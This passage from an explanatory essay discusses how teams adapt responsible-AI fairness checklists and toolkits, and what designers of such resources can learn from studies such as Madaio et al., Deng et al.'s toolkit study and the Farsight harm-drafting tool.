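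The benefit also depends on who takes part. If a PM customizes the checklist alone and hands out the tasks, the PM may learn a lot and the data scientists very little. Assigning the job to one person gives it a clear owner and requires fewer meetings, but it removes the discussion that the rest of the team was supposed to learn from. A PM who wants both could own the document and still bring disputed items to the whole team.

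Research on workplace learning makes the general idea plausible. For *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. They found that colleagues learn from one another when they reflect on a system's possible effects and work out together how to put a principle into practice, which is much of what adapting a checklist involves. They found a significant gap between this kind of learning and current training. In an earlier study, Madaio, Wang, Zaldivar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 educators across 16 organizations. They examined how learning materials emphasize computation and set procedures, which would leave a PM poorly prepared for questions about who gains power through a system.

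Neither study tested whether a group that adapts a checklist learns more than one that doesn't. Self-reports are common in this area. Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues ran workshops at Meta, after which participants reported that they understood responsible AI better and were more motivated to apply it (*Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners*, 2025). A more demanding test would ask people to identify the harms an unfamiliar system might cause, both before and after the exercise. Comparing the results of teams that adapted a checklist with those of teams that only discussed a finished one would show whether the adapting itself taught them anything.

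## What follows for tools that many teams reuse

If people learn about fairness by adapting a checklist, a designer who does all the adapting for them may take away some of that learning. Madaio and colleagues suggest that designers of responsible AI resources consider how to support "positive ambiguity", which would mean leaving parts of a resource unspecified on purpose and helping teams work out what belongs there.

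### The argument for leaving gaps

The argument starts from the premise that teams need local knowledge that no designer could have. A team that doesn't supply this knowledge risks falling into the portability trap. Supplying it can be a sensitizing process, so designers should leave room for that work instead of trying to write instructions so complete that nobody has to do it.

Madaio and colleagues take the idea from *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's book about corporate behaviour in the United States and Europe. As Madaio and colleagues describe the book, a broadly worded law can make companies responsible for working out what it requires in practice, which may give a larger role to the employees who interpret it. For example, if a law requires "reasonable" protection of personal data, someone in the company has to decide what is reasonable and may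 gain influence as a result.

The analogy is imperfect because a company that ignores a vague law may have to answer to a regulator, while a team that ignores a vague checklist item usually answers to nobody. Vague requirements can fail even when they are law. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's work on American anti-discrimination law and Waldman's on privacy. Faced with unclear mandates, firms set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, though their underlying practices might not change. The reviewers call this "symbolic compliance" and think it may already be emerging in responsible AI.

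Research on privacy supports both hope and suspicion about vague rules. A designer can reduce the risk by letting teams choose their own answer but requiring them to give one. The fairness checklist does this in places. Under item 3.4.b, a team that can't reduce a harm found in its prototype should document why, plan how to reduce it later and consider abandoning development. The team decides what to do but has to leave a record that others can question.

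What the designer leaves out also matters. Under item 2.2.a, a team defines its datasets using a list of things to consider, including possible sources, relevant regulations and the assumptions behind the choice. The team is given the questions and has to find the answers. With only an instruction to "consider fairness", it would have to find the questions too. Designers have good reason to leave the answers open, because their foresight is limited, but a designer who has studied many AI systems can usually foresee the questions.

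### Who fills the gaps

Wesley Deng, who led the 2026 review, had earlier watched people try to fill gaps of this kind. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) recruited 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each built a model from data on Portuguese secondary-school students to help teachers decide who needed tutoring. They then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two code libraries for measuring and reducing bias, and thought aloud while applying one of them to their model.

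Both toolkits leave important choices to the user, such as which characteristics are sensitive and which measure of fairness suits the problem. Nine participants assumed that sex was sensitive, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive characteristics. None of the seven considered whether other data might stand in for what they had removed. Most participants copied code directly from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to work out what a particular fairness measure or sensitive characteristic would imply.

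This complicates Wong's suggestion that designers might leave some content, such as example use cases, for workers to fill in. Without examples to copy, people in a hurry might think harder, or they might give up. In their toolkit study, Deng and colleagues instead recommend providing detailed examples for real applications, with warnings about common mistakes. Their participants were new to the toolkits and had only an hour, so an experienced team might cope better without examples.

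Madaio and colleagues leave open whether other resources require as much adapting as their checklist. The toolkit study suggests that toolkits require at least some. Participants wanted experts in education and law to help them choose sensitive characteristics, and one who needed methods for a recommendation system found that neither toolkit had them. But each participant worked alone, so the researchers couldn't observe colleagues assigning tasks or arguing about priorities, activities that make up much of the articulation work in the checklist study.

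Skill and goodwill may not be enough either. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) examine why people who share a strong ethical commitment still disagree about what it requires. They interviewed 14 people in law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Interviewees' professions and institutions shaped which concerns they noticed and which they acted on, narrowed or put off.

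Systems that look for signs of trafficking in escort advertisements rely on features that also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. If asked who such a system might harm, a police analyst may think first of the victims it misses, while a support worker may think first of the people it wrongly flags. Each would fill a blank space on a checklist with what their profession already knows. The checklist's designer can't prevent this but can specify who should take part. Item 4.5.a of the fairness checklist calls for input from affected groups and subject experts as well as the team, though somebody still has to find these people and pay for their time.

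### How much can a team change?

Madaio and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own proposal. They ask how far people can adapt a resource before it stops reflecting the processes, or even the values, that its designers intended. They leave this question for future research.

Whether an adapted checklist still works probably depends more on which parts a team changes than on how many. In the invented hospital project, the team deleted two of the suggested forms of user testing from item 3.4.a and kept a field pilot. The item still served its purpose, which is to find harms that the model's fairness criteria don't cover. If the team had instead decided to skip user testing whenever the model met those criteria, it would have defeated that purpose by changing a single condition.

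The hospital team could tell the difference because the item includes an explanation. Giving a reason for each item makes it easier for teams to adapt the wording without losing the point, and easier for an approver to see when they have lost it. The reasons make the checklist longer, though, and busy people may not read them. Including them also assumes that the designers' intentions deserve protection, which won't always be true. A hospital may know of a harm the designers overlooked, and rewriting an item to cover it would improve the checklist.

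### Fitting in or unsettling

Designers face another dilemma over how closely a resource should match the way teams already work. Ten of the 11 people in Deng and colleagues' toolkit study said their workplaces would adopt a toolkit only if it was easy to integrate into existing workflows. Eight remarked on how closely Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

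A resource that nobody uses can't reduce harm, which is a strong argument for designing resources to fit existing workflows. But Madaio and colleagues point out that those workflows may be part of the problem, because they leave little room for repeated work. The researchers ask how designers might make resources that "unsettle existing development workflows" and lead teams to pay more continuous attention to harm.

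Teams may also change the problem they are trying to solve to suit a tool. Seven participants in the toolkit study first treated the tutoring task as regression, which predicts a number such as a final grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts students into categories, after realizing that the toolkits supported it better. If a school had 20 tutoring places and the model labeled 60 students "at risk", predicted grades would help the school choose among the 60, but the label alone would not. Only two participants in the whole study expressed concern about changing a problem to suit a tool.

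A checklist may also fit a routine so well that people complete it without much thought. Researchers who submit papers to conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics fill in a checklist on responsible research. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyzed the answers for one of these conferences, EMNLP 2025, and found that 53% of authors dismissed potential risks or social impacts of their work, and that 44.9% of the justifications for answering "no" were brief or empty. Some of those papers may have carried little risk, and academic authors have different incentives from product teams. Still, including the checklist in the submission process did not get many of these authors to explain their answers.

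A team could perhaps combine the two approaches by keeping a familiar meeting but changing what people can decide there. The hospital team, which added its pilot results to an existing go-ahead meeting, could also agree not to proceed until someone explains in writing why three deteriorating patients who needed an interpreter are enough to judge by. That rule would disrupt the workflow, and a manager with a launch date would probably resist it.

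### Tailoring in advance

Many practitioners would prefer a resource already adapted to their kind of work. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and in more than 100 of them researchers reported that responsible AI resources were too abstract to apply to real development. Only 19 of the studies proposed new resources for a particular application, field or stage of development, and most of those addressed stages rather than fields or applications. The review excluded papers whose authors had built a tool without studying practitioners, so the 19 studies don't cover all the tailored resources that exist.

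Spotify's checklist is tailored in advance to music recommendation. Its designers worked out what bias might mean there, so teams that build similar systems don't each have to start from nothing.

Whether a checklist for a specific setting is worth writing depends partly on how many teams share that setting. Suppose, for illustration, that each hospital team spends 40 hours adapting a general checklist, and that a hospital version takes 300 hours to write and cuts the adapting to ten hours. The hospital version would save each team 30 hours, so it would make up for the writing time once ten teams had used it. A company with four hospital projects would lose time by writing one for itself, though a professional association might not. If teams learn from adapting a checklist, some of the 30 hours saved would have been training, which this calculation ignores.

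DrivenData's Deon checklist is a compromise because its templates are editable, but editing them takes technical skills that data scientists are more likely to have than the PMs who would probably do the customizing. An ordinary text document would remove that obstacle, but PMs would still need to know what to write in it.

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* describes a template that Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts. They based it on the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the ISO 42001 standard for managing AI. Its five sections cover a system's use and the teams behind it, its risks, ways to reduce them, its benefits, and who governs it. Teams can add, remove or reorder sections.

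The researchers tested the new report design on an app that assists people in meetings. Eight other practitioners and five compliance experts compared a completed report with a generic one that arranged mostly the same information differently. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope. They rated both as highly adaptable to other uses and to readers in different roles, so the study gives little reason to think the new design is much easier to adapt.

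The participants also did not have to adapt anything. Two people who had worked on the app answered 32 prompts, and two of the researchers sorted the answers into the template. Participants then read the result and judged how adaptable the template looked. In an ordinary company, someone on the team would have to gather and sort the answers. The template is also tailored to a task, assessing impact under particular rules, but not to a particular product or field, so a hospital team, for example, would still have to decide which patients to ask about.

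Tailored resources need testing as much as general ones do. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 responsible AI tools in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. The researchers had already excluded tools they considered too general or too narrow, so those that remained ought to be among the more practical ones. They warn that an unvalidated tool can create a false sense of assurance. A checklist with "hospital" in its title might do so more easily than a general one, because a team would have less reason to look for gaps.

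### Models that somebody else trained

Madaio and colleagues expected adapting to become far more common as teams built products on large pretrained models. The company that trains such a model intends it for many uses and can't assess the risks of each. The people who use the model in a bank, a school or a hospital then have to assess those risks, and they may not know which data it was trained on.

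The fairness checklist is a poor fit for this way of working. A team that rents a language model starts after someone else has made many of the choices in the Envision and Define phases. A team building a chatbot for patients can choose which conversations to test it on, but it can't choose, and may not be able to inspect, the text the model was trained on. For each checklist item, the team has to decide whether it applies, whether anyone could complete it, and whether it is the supplier's responsibility. Madaio and colleagues note that these decisions raise new questions about accountability.

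Later studies support parts of this expectation. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, user researchers and policy officers have said that generative systems feel more opaque than earlier ones and take more technical knowledge to evaluate. The developer of an application may also know little about how its supplier designed the model, while the supplier may lack the data on real users needed to check for bias. But most of the studies in the review concerned older kinds of machine learning, so they can't show how much more adapting teams now do.

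The people doing it may also be less prepared. Anyone who can write instructions in plain language, including designers, writers and lawyers, can now prototype an AI product. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten Google employees who built prototypes this way. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered possible harms while writing prompts.

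### Drafts from a language model

Wang and colleagues, including Madaio, built Farsight, a tool that uses a language model to help such people. It works inside the software where someone writes a prompt, and finds news reports of AI incidents related to the planned product. The language model then drafts a list of possible uses, the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer. The user can edit, delete or add to this list. The draft is, in effect, a first attempt at the local knowledge that a general checklist leaves out.

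The researchers tested Farsight with 42 people. Each person listed the possible harms of an AI email summarizer without help, then used one of three aids to consider a system that detects toxic text, and finally listed the harms of an article summarizer, again without help. The three aids were Farsight, a reduced version called Farsight Lite, and a general guide that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with a published list of harm categories.

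| Aid used between the two unaided tasks | Participants | Average change in harms listed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| General guide | 14 | −0.14 |

These results complicate the case for positive ambiguity. The people with the general guide had to fill in every gap themselves, and they listed no more harms afterwards than before. Those who received drafts about the system they were considering improved. People may learn more from correcting a specific suggestion than from answering an open question, at least when they are new to the subject.

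The experiment didn't isolate that explanation, because Farsight also differed from the guide in its interface and its news reports. Participants did the second unaided task right after using the aid, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasted. They listed more harms, but raters judged them neither more likely nor more severe on average. Agreement among the raters was also very low, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Participants worked individually, so the study doesn't show what a team learns by discussing a checklist.

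Farsight also leaves most of the adapting to people. Participants had to choose which drafted harms they agreed with and would report to colleagues and managers. The tool does not help users reduce harms.

Other researchers divide the work further in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), where AI components suggest scenarios to test, detect failures and draft reports for people auditing generative systems. The second part of the study involved four practitioners, whose jobs include work before and after these steps. One decides which areas of concern a testing team should investigate, another tracks findings through tickets and quarterly reports, and a third classifies the severity of reported failures.

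Language models have improved a lot since the Farsight experiment, and a team could now ask one to rewrite the whole fairness checklist for a hospital. The model might well suggest comparing patients who need an interpreter with those who don't. But the PM would still need the hospital's permission to use the records, a week of the data scientist's time, and someone with the authority to delay the launch if the comparison went badly.
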